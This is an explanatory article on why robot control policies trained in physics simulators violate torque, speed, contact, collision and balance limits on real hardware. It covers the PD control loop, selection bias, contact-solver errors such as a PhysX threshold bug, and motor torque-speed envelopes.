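# Why robot policies that keep their limits in simulation break them on hardware

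## From simulator to robot: how policies are trained and which limits they must keep

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a scoring rule called the reward rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In robotics the controller is usually a policy, which is a trained function, in most cases a neural network, that maps sensor readings to commands for the robot. Engineers generally train the policy in a simulator, where a physics engine such as MuJoCo or PhysX computes the robot's motion and contact, and then copy it onto the real robot.

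A robot's hardware limits are the bounds it must stay within on joint torque and speed, motor temperature, contact force, distance from obstacles, and balance. The robot violates a limit whenever it goes outside one of these bounds, even if nothing breaks. A policy can keep a limit through millions of simulated trials and violate it within minutes on hardware, because the simulator and the robot respond differently to the same commands. Roboticists call this difference the sim-to-real gap.

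### One policy, from training to deployment

Robot policies are trained in simulation because they need so many trials. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, estimate that learning a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions. On hardware, that would mean months of continuous operation, with mechanical wear, many falls, and a person standing by to set the robot upright. A simulated fall does no damage, and the program resets the robot automatically.

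In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) describe each stage of developing a walking policy for ANYmal C, a four-legged robot made by ANYbotics. They simulated 4,096 copies of the robot in parallel on one graphics card, all controlled by the same network. Fifty times per simulated second, the network received each copy's joint angles and speeds, its body velocity, the direction of gravity, its previous command and 108 measurements of terrain height, and returned a target angle for every joint. After every 24 of these steps, the training algorithm updated the network using the experience of all the copies. The 1,500 updates took under 20 minutes. These settings amount to about 147 million steps, or 34 days of experience for a single robot.

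The reward had nine terms, and following the commanded velocity earned the most. Torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of target, and knocks to the knees or shanks were penalised, but motor temperature was not. A trial ended if the body itself touched the ground. None of the reward terms set a hard limit, so training can settle on a gait that incurs the penalties. The torque penalty, for instance, was 0.00002 times the square of the torque, so one joint holding 50 N·m reduced the reward by only 0.05, while perfect velocity tracking added as much as 1. Constrained reinforcement learning instead maximises reward subject to explicit bounds on violations.

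Target angles still have to become torques. That is the job of the PD controller, a fast loop at each joint:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{*} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $\tau$ is the torque, $q^{*}$ the target angle from the policy, $q$ the measured angle and $\dot{q}$ the joint's speed. The engineer chooses the constants $K_p$ (stiffness) and $K_d$ (damping). With a stiffness of 25 N·m per radian and a damping of 0.5 N·m per rad/s, a joint 0.4 rad short of its target and moving toward it at 4 rad/s receives a torque of 10 − 2 = 8 N·m.

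The PD loop runs several times faster than the policy. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, use 50 policy outputs and 1,000 PD updates a second on the Go2, a small quadruped from the Chinese maker Unitree. *FlashSAC* (2026), a recent training method, uses 50 and 200. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, explain that a policy that commanded torque directly would have to run at around 1,000 updates a second. They also explain that the joint never reaches its target during the motion, so the target acts more like the far end of a spring. The policy therefore does not determine the torque by itself. Anything that leaves the joint at a different angle than in simulation changes the torque at the next PD update, and up to 20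 milliseconds can pass before the policy issues a new target.

For deployment, Rudin and colleagues froze the network, fed it readings from the real sensors, and sent its targets straight to the motors, with no filter or constraint check in between. Running a simulator-trained policy on a robot without further training is called zero-shot transfer. The robot went up and down stairs, but the terrain map built from its laser scanner was worse than the simulated one, so the team lowered the top commanded speed to 0.6 m/s.

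Since then, training has become faster for robots that are harder to control. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two humanoids in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. They value speed because engineers repeatedly train a policy, deploy it, find a mismatch on the hardware and correct the simulator before training again. Engineers therefore discover some limit violations by running the policy on the robot.

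### What enforces each limit on the real machine

**Torque** limits are comparatively easy for software to enforce, because a motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current. In ROS, a widely used open-source robot framework, a controller layer can reduce any command above the limit to the limit, according to the ROS page *Joint Safety Limits Explained*. Arms that work near people have stricter rules. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists limits of 87 N·m for the first four joints of the company's Research 3 arm and 12 N·m for the last three, and the controller aborts the motion if the commanded torque changes faster than 1,000 N·m per second. On small servos, an overcurrent can disable the motor until someone reboots it by hand, so the software of *Physical Atari* (2026), a platform for reinforcement learning on real robots, halts a joint when its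 current exceeds 1,200 mA.

Reducing a command protects the motor, but the leg then pushes less hard than the policy commanded, and the robot may lose its balance. The electronics also cannot limit torque that comes from outside the robot. In simulated humanoid falls, *SafeFall* (2025) reports a peak of 2.47 times a joint's designed capacity, even with a policy trained to soften the fall.

**Joint speed** has similar guards. The ROS layer applies a braking effort to a joint that moves too fast, while Franka's controller aborts the motion, at the cost of an interrupted task. On the Franka arm the permitted speed also depends on where the joint is. Towards the upper end of its range the rule is a braking-distance formula:

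$$\dot{q}_{\text{limit}}(q) = \min\left(\dot{q}_{\max},\ \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{2a\,(q_{\max}-q)} - \dot{q}_{\text{offset}}\right)\right)$$

where $a$ is a deceleration and $\dot{q}_{\text{offset}}$ a safety margin, both fixed per joint. The base joint may turn at 2.62 rad/s in mid-range, but at only about 0.44 rad/s when it is 0.1 rad from the end. A simulator that stores one top speed per joint would let a policy learn motions that the real arm aborts.

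**Temperature** usually has a firmware cutoff. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) loaded a Unitree A1 quadruped with 3 kg and walked it at 1 m/s under an ordinary policy. After about seven minutes, the front-left knee motor overheated and the robot stopped. Cheap servos can suffer permanent damage. *Nori A3* (2026), which describes a low-cost two-armed robot, explains that when a target lies behind an obstacle or outside the joint's range, the servo's own controller pushes harder and harder, and the stalled motor draws its maximum current until the windings overheat. The robot's builders write current and torque limits into each motor's permanent memory as a backup in case the main software fails.

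**Contact force** is harder to limit because the robot has to detect the contact first. The Franka arm infers a collision when a torque threshold is passed, according to ROS's *Struct Errors*, a list of the faults that its controller reports. Manufacturers' monitors on arms of this kind then lock the brakes, and Škerlj and Haddadin (2026), in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, warn that a locked arm can keep a person clamped. Feedback also cannot reduce the force of the initial blow, which the arm's inertia determines for the first 10 to 20 milliseconds. When Škerlj and Haddadin drove an arm into a rigid surface 30 times with a threshold of 15 N, the force peaked well above the threshold even with their fast reflex, and the excess took 0.12 seconds on average to subside. A walking robot's feet strike the ground at every step, and their contact force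 may not be monitored at all, as was the case with the ANYmal policy.

The software can guard against **collision**, meaning too little distance from an obstacle, only if someone has described the obstacle to it. Franka's controller checks whether the arm's links touch each other and whether the arm crosses a virtual wall, but neither check covers a box left on the table. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes the layers of protection that one team put around a learned policy on an industrial arm: joint limits 5 to 10 degrees inside the real ones, a set of poses known to be collision-free, a stop at 5 N of external force, and finally a button that lets the operator cut the power. Depending on what the arm hits, a collision can cause anything from a failed task to an injury.

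**Balance** has no safety cutoff. An industrial arm becomes safe when the operator's stop button cuts its power, but a walking biped falls over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, 2026) concludes that the safe state for such a robot is a controlled standstill, which depends on the same policy whose failure it may need to guard against. The paper's Unitree G1 humanoid took between 0.3 and 1 second to reach that state. In the tests of *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), one or two dynamic falls left an unprotected humanoid with cracked housings, damaged circuit boards, and jammed or broken actuators. Switching the motors off during a fall does not help. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) found that, of the responses it compared, going limp led to the hardest impacts.

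### Three routes to a violation

*The simulator has the limit wrong, or lacks it.* If a simulator doesn't compute motor temperatures, nothing in training discourages a policy from overheating the motors. Training episodes are often too short for heat to matter anyway; those of Rudin and colleagues lasted at most 20 seconds. Simulators can also get torque limits wrong. Bao and colleagues note that simulators frequently treat motors as perfect torque sources, but a real motor can deliver only certain combinations of torque and speed at a given supply voltage, known as its torque-speed envelope.

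*The limit is right, but the same commands lead the robot to different states on hardware.* Similarly, a driver who has learned on dry roads where to brake for a wall will hit it on ice. Ha and colleagues list ordinary sources of such differences in robots: motors that behave differently as they warm up, irregular communication delays, and soft feet that the simulator models as rigid. Under the PD formula, at the stiffness used above, a knee that ends up 0.2 rad further from its target than in simulation receives an extra 5 N·m, which may be enough to take it over a limit.

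*Training has selected behaviour that depends on a simulator error.* Suppose the driving game has a fence that cars can pass through at one corner. A player who practises only for lap times will eventually drive through it on every lap. A simulator exploit is behaviour that scores well only because it uses an error in the simulated physics. Ha and colleagues describe a common exploit in which a simulated humanoid, rewarded for moving forward, vibrates its joints at high frequency and glides. Most modelling errors affect a policy by accident, and many are harmless. But training steers the policy towards errors it can exploit, so the policy spends its time in the conditions where the simulator is least accurate.

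Engineers can often tell these causes apart using the robot's logs. They can run the simulator's limit check on the recorded angles, speeds and torques. If the check misses a real violation, the limit is missing or wrong. If it flags the violation, the robot has reached states that the policy avoided in simulation. If the policy's score in simulation collapses after engineers correct a suspected simulator error, the policy was exploiting that error. An incident can have more than one cause.

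Apart from constraints during training, engineers rely on three main remedies. Domain randomization trains the policy across many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters; Rudin and colleagues, for example, varied ground friction between 0.5 and 1.25. System identification fits the simulator's parameters, or added correction terms, to measurements of the real robot. Online adaptation adjusts the controller, or its estimate of the robot, while the robot runs.

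## How training finds and exploits errors in simulated physics

Training finds simulator errors because it compares very many behaviours and keeps those that score best. The more behaviours it compares, the more these errors tend to inflate the best score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### Picking the lowest of a thousand simulated torques

Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate gaits for a legged robot whose knee motor torque must stay below 25 N·m. Every gait would need 30 N·m on the real robot. The simulator's torque estimate for each gait has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 N·m. The team picks the gait with the lowest simulated torque.

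A single gait passes the limit only if the simulator errs by 5 N·m in its favour. That is 2.5 standard deviations, which happens about 0.6% of the time, so about six of the 1,000 gaits pass. The lowest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. The chosen gait therefore shows

$$30 - 3.24 \times 2 \approx 23.5\ \text{N·m}$$

in the simulator. It appears to leave a margin of 1.5 N·m, but on the robot it exceeds the limit by 5 N·m. The simulator has no overall bias here, since its errors average zero. The bias comes from choosing the lowest figure, and it grows with the number of gaits:

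| Gaits compared | Lowest simulated torque, on average | Chance that at least one passes 25 N·m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 N·m | 0.6% |
| 10 | 26.9 N·m | 6% |
| 100 | 25.0 N·m | 46% |
| 1,000 | 23.5 N·m | 99.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 20.3 N·m | nearly 100% |

The calculation assumes that all the gaits are equally good and that their errors are independent and normally distributed, but real gaits differ in quality. If their true torques also varied around 30 N·m with a standard deviation of 2 N·m, the selected gait would on average need 20.8 N·m in simulation but 25.4 N·m in reality. The search would still reduce the true torque, but only by half as much as it appeared to in simulation.

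Similar gaits also share errors. A simulator that underestimates friction in the knee does so for every gait, and an error that affects all the candidates equally doesn't change which one the search picks. A thousand similar gaits therefore behave like a smaller number of independent ones. But the assumption of normally distributed errors is probably too optimistic, because simulated contact is occasionally wrong by a huge amount and a search for the best score favours extremes. Reinforcement learning also adjusts one policy in small steps rather than picking from a fixed list, so it can move gradually towards behaviour that exploits an error and then refine it.

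Engineers can test whether a failure comes from an exploit or plain mismatch by saving the policy at several points during training, running each version on the robot, and comparing the measured torque with the simulated torque. If the simulator merely computes every torque 10% too low, a version that needs less torque in simulation also needs less on the robot. If training is exploiting an error, the simulated torque keeps falling while the measured torque stops improving or gets worse. It stops improving in the example of the 1,000 equal gaits, because the robot needs 30 N·m whichever gait training selects. It gets worse if the behaviour that triggers the error is also rougher on the machine. Some drone policies, for instance, have sent noisier commands to the motors after longer training. Engineers should compare the versions at the same speed, because training often makes a policy faster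 too, and a faster gait can break a limit through plain mismatch.

An easier check is to run the chosen gait in a second simulator. If that simulator's errors are independent of the first one's, the gait's torque there will be about 30 N·m, almost certainly over the limit. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, tried such swaps on standard balancing and running tasks, with 100 training runs for each combination. On one task, balancing a pole on a cart, policies trained in PyBullet, the Python version of the Bullet engine, averaged 182 points out of 200 in PyBullet and 2.4 in MuJoCo. Policies trained in MuJoCo with the same algorithm averaged 199 in MuJoCo and 112 in PyBullet.

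A drop like the one from 182 to 2.4 means that the policy depends on something specific to one engine. That may be an error or a harmless difference in how the two versions of the task define the cart. A policy that passes in both engines could still fail on the robot, because the engines may share a mistake. Swapping engines is useful for screening, but confirming that a policy works on hardware requires testing it on the robot.

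### How an engine pushes overlapping bodies apart

Contact is a common source of such errors. The engine moves simulated rigid bodies in small jumps, so they constantly overlap. This overlap, called penetration, is impossible for rigid bodies in reality. A foot coming down at 1 m/s covers 4 mm in a 4 ms physics step, so it can be 1 mm above the floor at one step and 3 mm below it at the next.

*Contact Reduction with Bounded Stiffness for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robot Assembly* (Vuong and Pham, 2023) divides the engine's work into three stages. Collision detection finds the bodies that overlap. Contact generation then describes the region where they touch as a set of points, each with a position, a direction and often a depth. The contact solver then computes how the bodies must move to separate. Engines differ in how quickly they remove the overlap.

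MuJoCo does it gradually. The *Computation* chapter of its documentation gives several reasons for such soft contacts. All real materials deform a little, and robot builders usually make the parts that touch the world soft on purpose. Computing friction between perfectly hard bodies is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, so many engines that assume hard bodies use poorly documented shortcuts.

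A soft solver treats an overlap like a compressed spring with just enough damping to stop it from bouncing. Genesis, another simulator, follows MuJoCo's convention, and the page Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* gives the rule:

$$a_{\text{ref}} = -b\,\dot{\phi} - k\,\phi$$

$\phi$ is the overlap, $\dot{\phi}$ is its rate of change, and $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the solver's target acceleration. The constants $b$ and $k$ are computed from a damping ratio and a time constant, which is roughly how long the overlap should take to disappear. MuJoCo's default time constant is 20 milliseconds, or five steps of 4 milliseconds.

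PhysX removes the overlap within one step, as Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, explain. To cover a distance $d$ in a step of length $h$, a body has to move at

$$v = \frac{d}{h}$$

so an overlap of 20 mm and a step of 4 milliseconds call for 5 m/s. Users can cap this speed through a setting called the maximum depenetration velocity.

The two approaches permit different errors. Under soft contact, a policy that keeps pushing can hold one part slightly inside another, so a simulated peg may sink into the rim of a hole where a real peg would jam. When the engine clears the overlap in one step, a deep overlap throws the parts apart with energy that nothing in the scene supplied. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, a heavy cube landed on a light one in PhysX and overlapped it by 32 mm. The light cube shot out at 63 m/s, 4.7 times the speed it could have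 reached by falling from the highest point in the scene. In the MuJoCo version of the test, nothing moved faster than free fall allows.

Soft contact can also be too stiff. Each contact point acts as a separate spring, so a surface that generates many points pushes back much harder than it should. Vuong and Pham simulated a box on a slope in MuJoCo, dividing the slope into small pieces that created up to 512 contact points. The excess force caused excess friction, and the box stuck. A real box slid to the bottom, and so did the simulated one once they limited the combined stiffness of the points. A policy trained on the sticky slope could learn to rely on grip that the real surface does not have.

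### The can that flew out of the basket

Zhou and colleagues mainly study contact errors in benchmarks, the fixed sets of simulated tasks researchers use to compare robot policies. They built SimuGuard, a tool that attaches to a benchmark's own test program and records every physics step. It flags an object when a contact sets it moving faster than gravity or the robot could. It can then replay the episode exactly or rerun it with one setting changed.

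In one episode of the benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, a policy called LingBot-VA placed a 10-gram can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond simulation step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. The jump added 2.4 joules of energy with no physical source. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure. A video shows the can flying but not the cause, because the jump happens between two camera frames.

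The tool found 99 such events on this task. At the moment of ejection, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between the can and the basket. But the can had moved less than 1 mm in that step, and in the 35 episodes the researchers traced, the two pieces reported as overlapping were typically 15 mm apart when the step began, so the overlap did not exist. PhysX removed it anyway. Clearing 21.5 mm in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of about 5.4 m/s, close to the 4.36 m/s change in the can's velocity.

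The cause was a single fixed number. PhysX builds complicated objects out of small convex pieces and uses a standard algorithm, GJK, to find the closest points of two pieces. GJK works with small triangles, and version 5.3.1 of PhysX, the one in RoboTwin, rejects a triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$ as too thin to use when

$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23} \approx 1.19 \times 10^{-7}$$

with lengths in metres. The cross product on the left is twice the triangle's area, so the test also rejects triangles that are well shaped but small. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm gives $(0.018^2)^2 \approx 1.05 \times 10^{-7}$ and fails. The pieces of a thin basket wall can be that small. After rejecting the triangle, the algorithm stops early with the wrong closest points, and the next stage picks a face on the wrong side of the piece. The reported depth is then the real gap plus the thickness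 of the piece.

Version 5.4.0 of PhysX lowered the threshold to $2^{-46}$. Zhou and colleagues fed the recorded positions of 20 false contacts into the engine's contact code. The code reproduced all 20 with the old threshold and none with the new one, and four genuine contacts kept their correct depth.

They also ran a stress test to see how each engine responds to an existing overlap of this size. They placed the can in the basket at 300 positions, nearly all with a real overlap of at least 5 mm, and released it with no robot in the scene. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and travelled 4 cm.

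| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed | Time to remove the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 3.3 ms |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX, removal speed capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, removal speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 169 ms |
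| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 10.6 ms |

Increasing the number of solver iterations made the ejection nearly twice as fast, although engineers might expect it to improve accuracy. MuJoCo ejected far more cans when the researchers shortened its time constant, so its advantage comes mostly from removing overlap between objects more slowly.

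Keeping the removal speed capped throughout helped LingBot-VA on the can task but reduced its successes on another basket task from 18 in 20 to 10, because the cap also changes ordinary contacts. Lowering the threshold worked better. On five tasks that involve baskets or bowls, LingBot-VA's successes rose from 89 in 100 to 98, and its episodes with an ejection fell from 12 to none. A second policy, HyVLA, improved from 269 successes in 300 to 290, and its episodes with an ejection fell from 40 to one. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's successes hardly changed, going from 721 in 780 to 719.

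This audit of simulated benchmarks establishes that widely used engines get contact badly wrong in ordinary tasks, but no robot was damaged, and nothing suggests that the policies had learned to exploit the error. The ejections usually lowered their scores, and RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. In training, though, the same error would distort the reward. It would penalize a policy for placing the can correctly, and sometimes give it reward it had not earned, since an ejected can may land back in the basket.

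These errors can also lead a team to pick the wrong policy for its robot if it chooses by simulated score. Zhou and colleagues tested five policies on a real two-armed robot, with 30 trials each. HyVLA ranked first in RoboTwin as released but fourth on the robot. The rank correlation between simulator and robot was 0.40 with the released engine and 0.97 with the repaired one, though there were only five policies and some of their scores were close. On RoboDojo, another PhysX benchmark, discounting the ejections did not change the ranking of eight policies, so the ejections do not explain that benchmark's gap between simulation and reality.

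MuJoCo produced fewer and slower ejections. They occurred in 2 of 400 episodes on one benchmark and 5 of 300 on another, and none was faster than 1.6 m/s. MuJoCo can also produce false contacts. In one episode it reported a mug 243 mm deep in a microwave oven's plate, while its own distance calculation gave 1.4 mm.

### Policies that learned to slide along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) describes two cases in which simulated creatures or agents surprised the people who evolved or trained them. In the first, from a 2018 collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, researchers tried to evolve walkers and got tall creatures that fell over and somersaulted. In the second, agents in an OpenAI hide-and-seek game used a flaw in the physics engine to surf on top of obstacles. Only the surfing exploited a simulator error. A tall body also covers ground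 when it falls in the real world, so the fault in the first case was in the scoring rule.

Kadian and colleagues then found an exploit involving a hardware limit, distance from obstacles. It occurred in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors in which researchers train policies to find their way to a goal. When a simulated robot hit a wall in Habitat, it slid along the surface. Many simulators with roots in video games allow this because it makes steering smoother for a human player. The policies learned to drive into walls and slide around corners, but a real robot with bump sensors stops when it touches a wall. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, which could pass through the wall, so some routes were measured as shorter than the shortest possible one.

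To measure the effect of sliding, the researchers scanned a laboratory room, built a replica of it in Habitat, and ran nine policies in both. The 810 runs included 40.5 hours on the real robot, a low-cost wheeled research machine called LoCoBot. With sliding on, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18 with sliding on and 0.844 with it off. Both comparisons used the same policies and simulated wheels with no random error, so sliding was the only difference.

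The correlation of 0.844 is itself subject to a small winner's curse, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and wheel noise on the same nine policies and reported the highest result. Selection alone can't explain a rise from 0.18, but a new set of policies might give a lower correlation.

Three of the nine policies had trained with sliding on. Each policy's score combines success with the directness of its route. In a larger set of simulated buildings, these three lost 42 to 47% of their score when the researchers turned sliding off, while the six that had trained without it lost 13 to 38%. The larger loss suggests that the three depended on sliding. Kadian and colleagues write that such policies fail disastrously in the real world, but their own robot results are less clear. Among the policies that used only a colour camera, the one trained with sliding scored 0.61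 on the robot, and the two trained without it scored 0.33 and 0.44. Those two had also trained with wheel noise, which may not have matched the real robot's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. Among the policies with a depth sensor, the one that scored highest on the robot had trained without sliding.

Six years later, Habitat still had sliding on by default. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, studied policies that must reach the place shown in a photograph. One published design, which had appeared to match much larger networks, succeeded in 83.6% of episodes when they trained and tested it with sliding on, but only 31.7% when they did both with sliding off. A larger network that had first learned to compare images in a separate task fell only from 90.5% to 81.7%. The drop doesn't come only from losing an exploit,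 because a robot that stops at walls also gets stuck more often, which makes the task harder.

### Pegs that pass through the rim

In assembly tasks, training favors penetration because the quickest way to get a peg into a hole is through the hole's edge. In *Midas*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) trained policies on the same insertion task in Bullet and in their own simulator, also called Midas. Their simulator prevents bodies from overlapping by computing the exact distance between surfaces, adding an energy that rises steeply as they approach each other, and checking each movement for collisions along the way.

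The peg had a radius of 35 mm and the hole 40 mm, so the peg could be at most 5 mm off centre without cutting into the wall. The reward favoured downward speed and finishing early, with no penalty for overlap between the peg and the wall. Chen and colleagues ran 200 simulated tests of each policy and recorded where the successfully inserted pegs came to rest. For the policy trained in Bullet, 95% of the end positions were more than 5 mm off centre, with the peg partly inside the wall, compared with none for the Midas policy. On a real arm, a peg that far off centre would press against the rim instead of going in.

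The Midas policy also learned faster, reaching over 90% success after about 20 rounds of training, compared with 75% in Bullet. When the team cut the clearance from 5 mm to 1 mm, the Midas policy still reached 85%. Bullet can also err in the opposite direction. It keeps a 1 mm margin around objects, and in another test it blocked a 9 mm beam from entering a 10 mm notch, which a real beam would enter easily.

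Engineers who want to keep a faster engine can instead make its errors unprofitable. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, call their method a simulation-aware policy update. In each training episode, a program samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg and finds the greatest depth, $d$, to which any of them enters the socket. The team compared ordinary training with three ways of using this depth:

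- *Filter only* ignores the whole episode if $d$ exceeds 1 mm.
- *Weight only* keeps every episode but multiplies its total reward by $1 - \tanh(d/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a constant. An episode with no overlap counts in full, and one with an overlap equal to $\epsilon$ counts for about 24%.
- *Filter and weight* ignores episodes above 1 mm and scales down the rest.

The team tested each policy in 5,000 simulated trials. Ordinary training, the filter alone and the weighting alone each produced success rates of at most 40%. Combining the filter and the weighting raised the rate to between 84.9 and 87.6%, depending on how much overlap the team allowed in a successful trial. The combination did best even when they counted every insertion, including those that cut through the socket. Removing the exploit therefore did not lower the policy's simulated success rate, perhaps because episodes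 with deep overlaps had been training it on contradictory information about where the hole was.

These percentages also come from simulation. On a real Franka arm, the complete IndustReal system succeeded in 83 to 99% of attempts, depending on the task, over 600 trials. That system also included a new reward, a training schedule and a method for correcting position errors on the robot, so the real-world success rates do not isolate the effect of penalising penetration.

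A penalty on penetration depth stops a policy from passing through the socket, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining contacts resemble real ones. In *ConCent*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) base the reward on contacts from a real demonstration. They record one demonstration of the task with a depth camera and replay the same robot movements in MuJoCo. An optimiser then adjusts the simulated shapes, which consist of many small spheres, until the simulated object moves as the real one did. The replay then shows which parts touched and in what order, and the policy is rewarded for bringing about those contacts but not for unrealistic ones that never appeared in the demonstration.

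The test was a child's shape sorter, with a 40 mm block and a 42 mm square hole. Every version used the same policy to pick up and align the block, and differed only in how the insertion was trained. On the real robot, the full method, which combines a contact reward with corrected shapes, inserted the block in 16 of 20 trials. Training with neither succeeded in 6 of 20. With the contact reward but without the corrected shapes, the robot succeeded 4 times, typically failing when the block jammed against the rim. With the corrected shapes and an ordinary hand-written reward, it succeeded 10 times.

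The contact reward therefore did not help until the simulated shapes were right. Even then, the correction reduced the average error in the block's position during the replay only from 13.1 to 9.1 mm, which is still several times the clearance of the hole. With 20 trials per version, the difference between 16 and 10 successes could be chance, but the difference between 16 and 6 is less likely to be. Kim and colleagues tested one task and counted insertions, so their results don't show how hard the block pressed on the rim. Other teams have measured such forces on real arms.

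## Motors that cannot deliver the simulated torque

A simulator's motor model, like its contact solver, can supply force that the hardware can't. Many simulators let a motor produce as much torque at high speed as at a standstill, which no real motor can do. A policy trained with such motors may rely on torque that the robot doesn't have.

### How supply voltage limits torque

An electric motor turns current into torque. A spinning motor also acts as a generator, producing a voltage that opposes the supply and grows in proportion to speed. Engineers call this voltage back-EMF, short for back electromotive force. Only the voltage left over can drive current through the windings. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, express this as a limit on torque and speed together:

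$$\left|\frac{\tau R}{K_t} + \frac{\omega}{K_v}\right| \le V_{\text{bus}}$$

$V_{\text{bus}}$ is the supply voltage, $R$ the winding resistance, $\tau$ the torque and $\omega$ the motor's speed. $K_t$ is the torque per ampere, and $K_v$ is the speed at which the back-EMF reaches one volt. The first term between the bars is the voltage needed to drive the current, and the second is the back-EMF. This inequality and a cap on torque together define the motor's torque-speed envelope.

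At 300 rad/s, a motor with a $K_v$ of 10 rad/s per volt generates 30 V of back-EMF. On a 48 V supply, that leaves 18 V, which drives 18 / 0.2 = 90 A through a resistance of 0.2 ohm. With a $K_t$ of 0.1 N·m per ampere, this current produces 9 N·m.

A simulator usually reads its motor limits from a robot description file, which lists a constant torque limit and a constant speed limit for each joint. If the torque limit is 20 N·m, the simulated motor can deliver 20 N·m even at 300 rad/s, where the real motor would need a 70 V supply to do the same.

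| Motor speed | Back-EMF | Torque the supply allows | Constant limit in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rad/s | 0 V | 24 N·m | 20 N·m |
| 80 rad/s | 8 V | 20 N·m | 20 N·m |
| 200 rad/s | 20 V | 14 N·m | 20 N·m |
| 300 rad/s | 30 V | 9 N·m | 20 N·m |
| 400 rad/s | 40 V | 4 N·m | 20 N·m |
| 480 rad/s | 48 V | 0 N·m | 20 N·m |

The file's speed limit doesn't solve the problem. Constant limits on torque and speed still allow the simulated motor to produce maximum torque at maximum speed, where the real motor can deliver the least torque.

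The torque-speed envelope also shrinks as the battery voltage drops. If the supply sags by an eighth, from 48 to 42 V, only 12 V remain to drive current at 300 rad/s, and the torque drops by a third, from 9 to 6 N·m.

Braking requires less voltage from the supply because back-EMF helps drive the current. Slowing the example motor with 20 N·m at 300 rad/s takes 40 V, of which back-EMF provides 30 V. *PhoneBot* (2026) includes this asymmetry in its motor model for a low-cost humanoid with a smartphone on board. The robot's small servos can drive a joint with 0.93 N·m at low speed and 0.08 N·m at top speed, but can brake with 1.4 N·m.

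### KAIST Hound with and without the envelope

Shin and colleagues tested how much the envelope matters on KAIST Hound, a 45 kg quadruped. They trained one policy without the envelope and another with it. To apply the envelope, the simulator converted each joint's torque and speed into motor values at every step and reduced any torque that lay outside it. Each policy could run at 6.5 m/s in the simulator it was trained in.

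At high speed, the first policy commanded torques outside the motors' torque envelope. The team then ran it in simulation with the envelope enforced. Below 3 m/s, its average reward didn't change because its commands were already feasible. From about 4 m/s, its reward was lower, and the drop grew with speed.

The treadmill results followed the same pattern. The team raised the speed in steps of 0.5 m/s and counted a step as a success if the robot kept up for 10 seconds. The policy trained without the envelope reached 4.5 m/s and fell at 5. The policy trained with it reached 6.5 m/s, then a record for an electric quadruped, and slid off the back of the belt at 7. On an athletics track, the second policy completed all nine 100-metre runs without falling, accelerating to 5.9 m/s in the run the team describes in detail. The treadmill comparison changed only the motor limits, so it is good evidence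 that they caused most of the difference. However, the team reports only one best speed for each policy, and training runs vary.

The envelope limits the simulated motor's torque and also trains the policy to issue fewer infeasible commands. A command outside the envelope produces no more torque than one on its edge, but it usually requires an abrupt change in the target angle, which the reward penalises. During training, the share of infeasible commands settled at a much lower level with the envelope than without it, though not at zero.

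A jump depends on the envelope even more than a run does, because the leg has to push hard while extending quickly. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes training a one-legged, 12 kg hopper to do a front flip. With constant limits, the policy completed the flip in simulation. When the researchers applied the envelope to the same policy, the simulated robot left the ground with too little spin and landed before completing the rotation. A policy trained with the envelope completed the flip on the real hopper. The researchers compared the two policies only in simulation, so the hardware flip shows that the corrected training works but not that the uncorrected policy would have failed.

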